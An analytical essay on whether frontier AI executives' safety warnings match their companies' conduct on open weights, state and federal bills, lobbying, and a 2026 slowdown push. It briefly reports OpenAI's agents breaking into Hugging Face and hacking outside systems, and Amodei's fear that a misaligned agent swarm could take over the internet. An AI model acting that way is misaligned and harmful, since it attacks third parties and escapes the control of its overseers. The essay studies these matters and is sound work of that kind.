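OpenAI and Google have released the weights of some models but kept their best ones closed. Calling a company "open" or "closed" hides this, and so would asking survey respondents only whether they support open-source AI.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, released in March 2023, left out the model's size, training data and methods, citing competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, predicted that within a few years it would be obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI was unwise. In January 2025, less than two weeks after DeepSeek released R1, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history on open-sourcing. By August the company had released gpt-oss, which anyone may use and modify, including commercially.

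Before that release, OpenAI tested how much the larger gpt-oss model could help with the practical side of dangerous biology. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and that open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. The best models scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

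Whether this result is reassuring depends on what gpt-oss is compared with. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes broad agreement that people should judge an open release by its "marginal" risk, the danger it adds to what is already available. By that standard gpt-oss added little, because anyone could already download the Chinese models. But the standard lets small increases add up. If each new open model may be two points more dangerous than the last, ten releases can add twenty points without any developer breaking the rule.

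Meta changed its position twice. In July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced, according to The Decoder's *Meta sees early signs of self improving AI*. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, read this as a sign that the company might be preparing to open-source less. By spring 2026, Meta planned to keep its next models closed at first and release open versions later. MediaPost's *Meta Hybrid Superintelligence Could Shift To Mostly Closed AI Models* attributes the delay in releasing open versions to safety and to protecting proprietary work.

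On 10 August 2026, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer. It also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 "in the coming weeks", according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026). Muse Spark 1.2 was the most advanced model Meta had on the market. Zuckerberg's argument for openness was now mostly about competition with China. In an essay quoted in Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026), he opposed restricting foreign open models and wanted the government to remove hurdles for American ones.

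Meta had already joined Microsoft, Nvidia and 22 other organizations in signing NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter dated 24 July. The signers admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign. Two investment firms with e/acc supporters among their leaders did: Andreessen Horowitz (Marc Andreessen) and Y Combinator (Garry Tan). This somewhat supports the prediction that accelerationists favor open weights.

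### Safety reasons and business reasons

Each of these companies makes a safety argument that suits its business. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell access to closed models, and free copies would compete with them. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, so it gains when more organizations run their own. Other signers of the July letter sell software built on models and want those models to be cheap. DeepSeek's openness may also help it win foreign customers who wouldn't send their data to a company in China.

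The arguments may still be sincere and correct, but Anthropic's record is weak evidence of its motives, because both fear of misuse and a wish to protect sales would lead it to keep Claude closed. Meta's record is better evidence, because its policy changed.

The commercial explanation of Meta's changes is that it closed its models when it hoped to lead and opened them when it was behind. Meta makes its money from advertising, so giving a model away costs it less than it would cost OpenAI, and a good free model hurts rivals who charge. But the timing doesn't fit perfectly. MediaPost cites a March 2026 New York Times report that Meta's next model had performed worse than its rivals' on coding, reasoning and writing, and the company still planned to keep its new models closed at first. A safety explanation is also possible, since Meta could have used the closed period to look for dangers and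 found them manageable. Zuckerberg's 2025 warning was also about superintelligence, which Muse Spark is not. Meta could strengthen this explanation by publishing what it tested between the closed launch and the decision to release, and which results would have stopped the release.

A company that closes its models only because it fears misuse should be willing to release its old ones. The best open models trail the best closed ones by four to eight months according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and by six to twelve according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). A closed model from two years ago is therefore probably less capable than several that anyone can download, and releasing it would give a criminal almost nothing new. If a company refuses, it probably has another reason, such as hiding its designs from competitors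 or avoiding lawsuits over its training data.

The same reasoning applies to companies that praise openness. Releasing the weights is enough if they mainly want customers to build on their products. Companies that want outsiders to be able to check their models should also release the training data and code, or at least let independent researchers examine them, even though this could lead to copyright claims.

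Of the four practices, whether a company allows outside inspection is the best evidence of its motives, because inspection creates no copies that a criminal could download. A company that keeps its weights closed for safety has little safety reason to refuse a trustworthy inspector, though it may have secrets to protect. A company that keeps its weights closed and also refuses inspectors is more likely doing both for business reasons.

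## Whether executives' statements match their companies' actions

The executives who run the frontier AI companies are too few and too guarded for a useful survey, and a survey of five people would not stay anonymous for long. Outsiders have to infer what the executives believe from their statements and actions.

General polls of chief executives don't fill this gap. CNN reported that at a Yale summit in June 2023, 42 percent of 119 chief executives said AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years. Most of them ran companies that buy AI, such as Walmart and Coca-Cola, so the result shows how common the worry was among business leaders but not what OpenAI's leaders think. Larger polls, such as PwC's annual survey of several thousand chief executives, mostly cover whether AI has raised revenue or cut costs.

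### Three explanations for a warning

The simplest explanation is that executives mean what they say, and some were saying it before they had AI products to sell. In February 2015, ten months before he helped announce OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) recalls that he was working on AI's risks by 2016, long before he co-founded Anthropic. Karpf (2026), a harsh critic, argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* against trusting Amodei with so much power but thinks his concern is genuine. Karpf does not say the same of Altman or Elon Musk.

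Another explanation is self-interest, since warnings advertise a product's power and invite rules that burden competitors. Andrew Lensen, who teaches AI at Victoria University of Wellington, recommends some skepticism for this reason in *Should we put the brakes on AI?* (Tribe, 2026). The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* makes the same charge against Amodei, who had compared future AI systems to "weaponizable nuclear materials." Karpf makes a more careful version of the argument. He points out that Amodei wants the government to require the kinds of testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, so a new law would burden Anthropic less than a rival that does neither.

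Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Other companies, he says, then take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and says it works better when Anthropic is in the lead. If he is right, almost anything that helps Anthropic commercially also helps safety, which makes it very hard for outsiders to tell whether the company is acting for profit or for safety.

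The third explanation is that executives are sincere, but competition keeps them from slowing down. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations, compares Anthropic and OpenAI to the players in a prisoner's dilemma. Even if each would rather both slow down than both race, a company that slows down alone loses customers and influence to the other, so each keeps racing whatever it expects its rival to do. This would explain the behavior that puzzles Thompson (2026), who writes in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* that AI's leaders use their essays to beg the world to make them slow down, then go back to work and speed up.

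This explanation can excuse anything, because a company that never slows down looks the same whether its leaders are trapped or don't care. But trapped leaders should act differently in other ways. They should support binding rules that apply to everyone, including rules that would cost their own company money, and their lobbyists should not oppose those rules. They should also take whatever precautions they can manage alone.

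### How much an act can reveal

An act like Jacob Coxon's resignation, which people seldom perform unless they hold the stated belief, is called a costly signal. A little arithmetic shows why it is better evidence than a speech. Suppose that before any evidence comes in, an executive is equally likely to be a believer, who really thinks AI could cause a catastrophe, or a non-believer. Let b be the share of believers who would do a certain thing, and n the share of non-believers who would do it. If the executive does it, the chance that he is a believer becomes

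b / (b + n).

If an executive has a 50 percent chance of believing AI is dangerous, and 90 percent of believers and 70 percent of non-believers would issue a public warning, whether for publicity or another reason in the non-believers' case, a warning raises that chance only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7), or 56 percent. If 30 percent of believers and 5 percent of non-believers would give up a large amount of money, doing so raises the chance from 50 percent to 0.30 / 0.35, or 86 percent.

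| What the executive might do | Believers who would | Non-believers who would | Chance he believes it, if he does it | Chance he believes it, if he doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the public | 90% | 70% | 56% | 25% |
| Make a costly sacrifice | 30% | 5% | 86% | 42% |
| Make the same sacrifice under fierce competition | 10% | 5% | 67% | 49% |

These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured how non-believing executives behave, but the pattern doesn't depend much on the exact figures. A warning is weak evidence of belief because executives have reasons to give one whether or not they believe it. Not making a sacrifice is weak evidence of disbelief because most believers wouldn't make one either. In the last row, where competition stops most believers from acting, doing nothing hardly changes the odds that an executive is a believer. People who call executives hypocrites for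 continuing to build AI often overlook how little inaction reveals about belief.

An act counts as a sacrifice only if the executive expected to lose something by it and had no other good reason for it. TIME reported that Anthropic finished a version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly for fear of setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became a household name. Holding Claude back probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, but nobody knew that at the time, so the decision is weaker evidence of Amodei's beliefs than the size of the loss suggests.

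### What the companies did about actual bills

Favoring regulation in general is easy, so a company's position on a particular bill is a better test. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, ended up close to SB 53.

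The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024 and then offered companies a voluntary code of practice as one way to comply with the rules for general-purpose models. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal for ten years of federal pre-emption, which would have stopped American states from making their own AI laws.

A dash in the table means that the company took no prominent public position.

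| Company | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code of practice | Federal pre-emption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ambivalent | Endorsed it | Welcomed the final version | Signed | Against the 2025 proposal; against broad pre-emption in 2026 |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked the state to accept compliance with federal or EU arrangements instead | Welcomed the final version | Signed | Asked for it in March 2025 |
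| Google | Opposed | – | – | Signed, with reservations | Asked for it in March 2025 |
| Meta | Opposed | Called it a positive step once it was law | – | Refused | Lobbied for the 2025 proposal, according to the Financial Times |
| xAI | Musk supported it | – | – | Signed only the chapter on safety and security | – |

OpenAI's record is the hardest to reconcile with its leaders' statements. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that he favored a federal agency to license powerful models. In August 2024 the company opposed SB 1047, arguing in a letter to the bill's sponsor that rules for frontier AI should come from the federal government. In March 2025 it asked the White House for relief from state laws and proposed a voluntary federal arrangement in return. Together, the 2024 and 2025 positions would have left OpenAI with no binding rules on frontier safety. Self-interest explains this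 best, although a company may sincerely prefer one national rule to fifty different ones.

Anthropic was less enthusiastic about SB 1047 than its reputation might suggest. It first asked for amendments, and in August 2024 it told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though it wasn't certain. In a post on X archived by The Code, a defender of Anthropic's proposals disputes the charge that the company wants rules to crush smaller rivals. The writer notes that SB 53 exempts companies below $500 million and that Anthropic objected to a lower threshold in SB 1047, and says the company would prefer to slow only the very best models, leaving those behind free to catch up.

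These details are good evidence against the idea that Anthropic wants to use the law to shut out start-ups. They don't rebut Karpf's argument, because Anthropic could still gain an advantage over OpenAI, Google or Meta if a law made those companies copy what Anthropic already does. For the same reason, endorsing SB 53 was not much of a sacrifice. SB 1047 would have been a greater burden on Anthropic, and its support for that bill was lukewarm.

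Musk supported SB 1047 even though the bill would probably have covered xAI. He had also warned about AI before, though his record was uneven. In March 2023, within weeks of setting up xAI, he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. A pause at that time would have held back OpenAI more than xAI, which had not yet built anything.

### Lobbyists, trade associations and donors

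Lobbying reports are limited evidence of what executives believe, because American companies must report how much they spend and which bills they discuss with Congress, but not which side they took. In 2024 OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000. Meta reported about $24 million, a total that also covers lobbying on children's safety, privacy and many other subjects.

A company can fight a bill through a trade association without putting its own name on the letter. TechNet, whose members include Google and Meta, opposed SB 1047, but both companies also opposed it openly, so TechNet's opposition is no further evidence of their views. When a company has said nothing itself, its membership is weak evidence of its view, because associations take positions that some of their members dislike.

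In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, accuses technology companies of a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists and trade associations "to do the very opposite." His example was OpenAI, which he said had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. That same month, OpenAI published a plan for national rules with "common testing and independent-assessment requirements," according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). OpenAI could argue that the two positions are consistent because audits should be federal, the argument it had used against SB 1047. That would be more convincing if it backed a specific federal bill with mandatory audits.

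Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state regulation of AI, campaigned against Bores when he ran for Congress. Its largest donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Brockman gave his own money, so the donation is better evidence of his views than of OpenAI's, and the company had publicly welcomed the law Bores sponsored. But Brockman is too senior for his political spending to be ignored. Musk also gave his own money in the 2024 election, more than $250 million, mostly to help elect Donald Trump, but AI was only one of many issues at stake.

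Anthropic's and Meta's election funding plans match the positions they took on AI in public. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. The New York Times reported the same month that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state races to help candidates friendly to the AI industry. Anthropic's donation is hard to explain if the company secretly wants no regulation, but it doesn't prove that the company is sincere about extinction risk, since Anthropic could also be funding rules that suit it.

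### The calls for a slowdown in September 2026

By the summer of 2026, company leaders were talking openly about slowing AI development. Altman said in July that he had discussed the "need" to pace AI with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped shape the language of the *Pacing the Frontier* petition, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic endorsed the petition as a company, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, but neither step obliged anyone to act.

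OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face, but still released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Three days later Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer." The same day, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern." On 8 September it announced that an unreleased model, stronger than Astra, had proved one of the Millennium Prize problems, and Coxon resigned that evening.

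On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly. In 2023, he had thought a slowdown made little sense because researchers could learn little about controlling stronger models from the weak ones they had. He changed his mind because AI was speeding up its own development and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned swarm of agents could do. He feared that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

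Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic countries coordinate limits on the pace of progress, and that governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic promised to take only the first of these steps on its own, and OpenAI later made the same promise.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the leaders of three rival companies agreed with Dario Amodei within nine hours. Musk wrote that "Dario is right." Altman agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but left the details open. Mark Zuckerberg pushed back against a coordinated slowdown. David Sacks, the former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know it was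 "just another bid for regulatory capture."

Sacks was asking companies to show their sincerity by making a sacrifice, but his test is too strict. He treats a company's failure to slow down on its own as proof of bad faith, when a company that wanted to slow down but felt trapped by competition would also keep going. In his essay, Amodei argues that even a joint slowdown should be limited, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if American companies gave up more than their lead over China. Critics can fairly reply that a company could give up some of its lead without giving up all of it.

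### Antitrust law as an obstacle and an excuse

American companies that agree with each other to limit what they produce can break antitrust law, even if their reasons are good. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, raised this problem in June, after Anthropic floated a coordinated and verified pause. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes real concern inside frontier AI labs that working together on safety could attract regulators' attention.

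The Associated Press reported that Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks. Altman said safety work did not have to wait for one. On 18 September, six days after the executives' exchange, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of Musk's SpaceX). They alleged that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

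The lawsuit makes it harder to dismiss the legal risk as an invention, whatever the court decides. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, still call the request for an exemption a ruse. Their suspicion has some basis, because an exemption written for safety talks could also protect conversations about prices or products. A waiver would be much less useful to a cartel if it covered only safety standards and required officials to attend and minutes to be published. Companies that really want to talk about safety should be willing to accept those conditions.

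Antitrust law doesn't stop a company from slowing down on its own, and it generally lets competitors jointly ask the government for a law that would slow them all, so it is a weaker reason not to slow down than executives sometimes imply.

### From the White House accord to Anthropic's draft bill

On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and Brockman signed for OpenAI. The accord calls for internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent board members to oversee it all, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It has no legal force, though President Trump called it morally binding. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start," while Sacks treated the matter as largely settled,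 according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

Almost every large American developer signed, including Zuckerberg, who had opposed a coordinated slowdown, so signing is very weak evidence of what any of them believes. In the formula, b and n would be nearly equal and the odds would barely change. The companies' later conduct will be more informative. For example, a non-believer would avoid appointing an auditor with the power to publish bad news.

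Development continued that same day. OpenAI presented new products at its developer conference, including a more autonomous personal assistant. During Altman's speech, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding. Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." That warning is weaker evidence of belief than it sounds, because lawyers list every risk they can think of in a prospectus to protect the company from lawsuits.

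On 16 October Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would not have needed a license, and the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

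Six weeks later Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a floor, with states free to go further in most areas, and that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes these passages and strongly agrees with them. Perhaps the draft was badly worded and the essay describes what Anthropic wanted all along, or perhaps Anthropic asked for less regulation in private and changed its position when the draft leaked. The next draft should help settle this, because its legal text will show which state laws would survive.

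### What slowing down has cost so far

Amodei's essay of 30 November came with two new delays to Anthropic's own work. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using it in research to improve later models. This wait may grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic would also delay the start of training for its next model, by at least six weeks according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

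The 14-day wait is a minor constraint, much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. If a company trains a new frontier model every 90 days, a 14-day wait would keep the newest model out of capabilities research for about a sixth of the time, and researchers could use the previous model in the meantime. A 90-day wait would mean that no model helped to build its immediate successor. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the offer inadequate. He optimistically assumes that once AI takes over its own improvement, it needs six more generations of Claude to reach dangerous capabilities, in which case the waits would add only 84 days in total.

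The six-week delay is more significant, since a rival can use six weeks to catch up. But outsiders have only Anthropic's word for the reason, and a company might also put off a training run because its chips were late or its data wasn't ready. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic could confirm the reason if the company let them publish what they saw. Karpf doubts that such evaluators can stay independent when the company decides what access they get and can offer them much better-paid jobs.

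Investors don't seem to have expected the new promises to hurt Anthropic, whose shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, Parekh reports. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, especially for a stock that had been public for less than two weeks. The September statements may have been riskier, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and AI stocks fell in the days after the statements.

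Whether a company goes public is a poor test of its executives' sincerity. Karpf counts Anthropic's share sale against Amodei, calling him "not worried enough to delay." Altman did delay OpenAI's, saying that the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better while private. But OpenAI kept raising money privately, and a private company also avoids public scrutiny of its accounts. Executives might sell shares to keep up with competitors, or hold back to avoid pressure from shareholders, whether or not they believe the warnings.

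Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. For example, in September 2025 the company stopped selling Claude to Chinese-owned firms, at a cost it estimated in the hundreds of millions of dollars. In early 2026 it refused to let the US military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. These decisions are mainly evidence that Anthropic's leaders worry about what people will do with AI, and weaker evidence of whether they fear losing control of it.

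When a company drops a promise that has become hard to keep, that is also evidence of what its executives believe. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received it. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop training more powerful models if it couldn't guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic executive, told TIME that it no longer made sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. Kaplan was giving the competition explanation, but a company that had never meant to stop could say the same.

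OpenAI's charter contains an even more demanding promise. If a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project." According to the charter, a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI has never invoked the clause. It can always decide that a rival doesn't share its values, so it will probably never have to give anything up to keep the promise.

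### How each company's record fits

| Company | What its leader has said about risk | Money in elections, as reported by early 2026 | Clearest acts against its commercial interest | Explanation that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei: AI could escape control, and companies must slow down | $20 million from the company, for candidates who favor safeguards | Gave up Chinese and US government sales; put off its next model | Sincere, but constrained by competition |
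| OpenAI | Altman: pacing is worth its considerable cost | Brockman's private donations against strict state rules | Paused parts of frontier development | Mixed, with self-interest strongest on legislation |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis: Amodei's direction is correct | No AI campaign group of its own | None prominent | Too little evidence to choose |
| Meta | Zuckerberg: against a coordinated slowdown | $65 million planned by the company, for candidates friendly to the industry | None prominent | None needed, since its words and conduct agree |
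| xAI | Musk: "Dario is right" | Musk's private donations, not mainly about AI | Musk's support for SB 1047 | Competition or self-interest |

Anthropic's record is the best evidence of sincerity in the group, though self-interest could also explain its support for rules that match its own practices. OpenAI's partial pause is weaker evidence, because any company would probably stop and investigate if its software had just attacked another business. OpenAI's positions on state bills are more revealing, since nothing forced it to oppose them.

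Google's case shows that one executive's statements may not reflect the company's beliefs. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, signed a statement in 2023 that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and he may well have meant it. But he doesn't run Google's lobbying, and Google has advertising, search and cloud businesses to protect. His warnings and Google's opposition to SB 1047 can both be sincere, because they come from different people.

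Meta's consistency doesn't prove that Zuckerberg is candid either. He could privately be more worried than he sounds, since a public warning would undercut Meta's case against regulation. xAI is the hardest to judge because its leader, Elon Musk, has called for slowing AI while trying to catch up with the leading companies. A slowdown that held back only the best models, the kind Anthropic prefers, would give him time to catch up.

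## Whether views on risk, openness and regulation go together

Elon Musk thinks AI is dangerous, but he also builds it. Someone who knew only his view of the danger would probably have guessed that he didn't. If camps exist in the strong sense, such wrong guesses should be rare, because a developer's view on one issue should predict most of their views on the others.

Views can also be correlated without dividing researchers into camps. Suppose researchers are spread evenly from relaxed to alarmed about risk, and support for regulation rises steadily with alarm. Their views on risk would then predict their views on regulation, but no gap would separate one camp from another. Showing that camps exist therefore requires evidence of a gap between groups as well as a correlation between views.

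### Two camps from ten evenly spaced people

Suppose ten researchers rate their concern about AI from 1 to 10, and each gives a different number. K-means, a common grouping method, divides people into however many groups the analyst chooses, keeping the members of each group as similar as possible. If the analyst chooses two, the people who answered 1 to 5 form one group and those who answered 6 to 10 form the other. The averages are 3 and 8, so the analyst could report a relaxed camp and an alarmed camp, five points apart. But the person who answered 5 is only one point from the person who answered 6, who is in the other camp, and four points from the person who answered 1, who is in the same camp.

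Trying different numbers of groups can catch this mistake. The table compares these ten people with ten others who do form two camps, with answers of 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 9, 9, 9, 10 and 10. It shows how much of the variation in each set of answers (measured by squared distances from the average) the grouping accounts for.

| Number of groups | Evenly spaced answers | Two real camps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76% | 98% |
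| 3 | 89% | 99% |
| 4 | 94% | 100% |

When the answers form two real camps, two groups account for almost all the variation and a third adds very little. Two groups also account for 76 percent of the variation in evenly spaced answers, which could look like strong evidence of two camps on its own. But a third group adds another 13 points, so there is no good reason to stop at two.

Analysts should also repeat the grouping on new people, in case the groups reflect the quirks of one sample. This check would not have caught the mistake above, because a second set of evenly spread answers would also split near the middle. As a third check, analysts can test whether the groups differ on questions not used to form them.

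Field described two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent, but they have not passed these checks. He selected the statements with the strongest correlations and identified the camps from a diagram of those correlations, which groups statements rather than people. He doesn't report comparing different numbers of groups or testing the result on a second sample.

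Bao and colleagues' five profiles come from a method designed to sort people into groups, and analysts who use it normally compare results with different numbers of groups. But nobody seems to have repeated the analysis on a new sample of scientists. The profiles also cover only perceived risks and benefits, so they can't show whether either is related to views on open weights.

The most direct evidence against the idea that views fall into a few distinct camps comes from an older survey, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022). It covered researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced today's language models. In May and June 2022, 327 people who had recently published at least two papers at the field's main venues responded to 32 statements. They were about 5 percent of those who qualified.

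The team then used principal component analysis to find the scales that best captured the differences between respondents. The best single scale, which ran roughly from enthusiasm for ever-larger models to doubt about them, captured 11.7 percent of the variation. It took 34 scales to capture 80 percent. Michael and colleagues concluded that describing the field as a few opposing camps would miss a great deal of disagreement within each camp. However, the analysis also included details such as people's jobs and countries, so one scale might have captured more if the analysis had covered only opinions about risk and policy.

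### How well one view predicts another

A correlation, r, is 0 when two views are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly. To see what a value in between means, suppose that two opinions each divide researchers in half and that the underlying views follow bell curves. Someone who knows which side a researcher takes on one issue can then guess the other correctly with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

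If two views have a correlation of 0.3, guessing a person's side on one from their side on the other is right 60 percent of the time, only ten points better than a coin toss. Guessing right 80 percent of the time takes a correlation of about 0.8.

The correlations that Field reports are mostly far below that. The view that AGI is too far away to worry about had a correlation of 0.33 with the view that people overstate catastrophic risks, which is enough to guess one answer from the other correctly about 61 percent of the time. Its correlation with wanting AGI sooner was only 0.09, which could easily be chance. So people who thought AGI was too far away to worry about were not clearly more eager to build it quickly, whereas a typical accelerationist would be.

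The table lists the main links between issues that other surveys have reported.

| Survey | Researchers who held this view | Were more likely to |
|---|---|---|
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | AGI is inevitable | Want AI developed as quickly as possible |
| The same | AGI is inevitable | See more benefits than risks |
| The same | AGI is inevitable | Name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% v 1%) |
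| The same | AGI is inevitable | Name privacy as their main worry (5% v 2%) |
| Michael and colleagues, 2022 | AGI should be a priority for the field | Think recent progress is leading toward it (74% v 37%) |
| The same | Private firms have too much influence | Think the field focuses too much on scale (r = 0.43) |
| The same | NLP's future impact will not be good | Find an AI catastrophe plausible (60% v 32%) |

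The first four rows don't fit any one camp. Researchers who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to want fast development, like accelerationists, but also more likely to name as worries existential risk, like doomers, and privacy, like the ethics camp. O'Donovan and colleagues compared many worries, so a few of their links could be chance, but the link with privacy is far too strong to be chance.

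The same people may not have held all these views. Among those who believed AGI was coming, some may have wanted it quickly and others may have feared it. Tech Brew reported the link with seeing more benefits than risks, but neither account shows whether the people who named existential risk were for or against moving quickly.

The best test of whether people who fear AI more also favor more caution would be to compare their P(doom) with the pace of development they prefer. Field came close to this, and he describes the link between when people wanted AGI and how seriously they took the risk as one of the strongest in his data. But only 7 percent of his respondents, about eight people, wanted AGI never to be built, so the averages for that group could change a lot in a new sample.

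Grace and colleagues asked researchers about both extinction and the preferred speed of AI progress. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the two sets of answers, though the anonymized data are public. In the published totals for 2023, 58 percent of researchers gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance, while only about 35 percent wanted slower progress. If those who answered the question about speed were typical, at least 23 percent therefore saw that much danger without wanting a slowdown.

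The totals support a much weaker conclusion about the 38 percent of the sample who saw at least a 10 percent chance. The overlap between this group and the people who didn't want slower progress could be as small as 3 percent of the sample, and it would be about 25 percent if the two views were unrelated. Comparing individual answers would show whether the people with the highest estimates are the ones who want slower progress.

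Openness is the hardest issue to connect with the others. The surveys by Field and by Grace and colleagues don't cover it. O'Donovan and colleagues asked the same people about their worries, the speed of development and whether advanced models should be open source, but they don't report whether supporters of open source answered the other two questions differently from other respondents. No survey of AI researchers seems to cover extinction risk, open weights and binding regulation together.

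The 2022 NLP survey had the nearest equivalent. Of those who took a side, 36 percent found an AI catastrophe this century plausible, 59 percent thought it unethical to build and publicly release a system that people could easily misuse, and 41 percent thought governments should regulate NLP systems. The statement about catastrophe was in a different part of the questionnaire from the other two. Michael and colleagues list the 20 strongest correlations between statements in different parts, and the weakest is 0.28. The list doesn't include the correlation of catastrophe with either release or regulation, so neither can be stronger than about 0.28. By the formula above, someone who knew whether a respondent found a catastrophe plausible could have correctly guessed their view on either of the other statements at most 59 percent of the time.

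This is the best published evidence against the full package, but it has weaknesses. People answer vague statements inconsistently, which makes correlations look smaller than they are. Several respondents complained that their answer about regulation depended on what it would cover. Michael and colleagues also note that some respondents may have recognized a statement as a camp's slogan and answered according to whether they liked that camp, which would make views look more tightly packaged than they are. Both problems could be worse now that the camps are much better known.

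### Combinations the stereotypes exclude

Some people who fear human extinction build frontier models. Musk said in March 2024 that there was "some chance that it will end humanity," which he put at about 10 or 20 percent, and he kept building AI. Shengjia Zhao, whom Meta named chief scientist of its superintelligence lab in 2025, expressed a milder concern in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier*. He wrote that AI able to surpass the best people on almost every measure of intelligence was very close and would bring "unprecedented social and safety risks." Fearing AI and building it are consistent if someone believes that others will build it anyway and that it's better for worried people to be in the lead, though that belief is also very convenient for anyone who wants to keep building.

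Musk, too, both fears extinction and releases open weights. xAI released the weights of its Grok-1 model in the same month that he gave his estimate. He had a competitive reason, since xAI was behind OpenAI and he had just sued OpenAI, partly for keeping its models closed. But someone who fears extinction might also support open weights on principle, if their greatest fear is that one company or government will use superintelligent AI to take permanent control.

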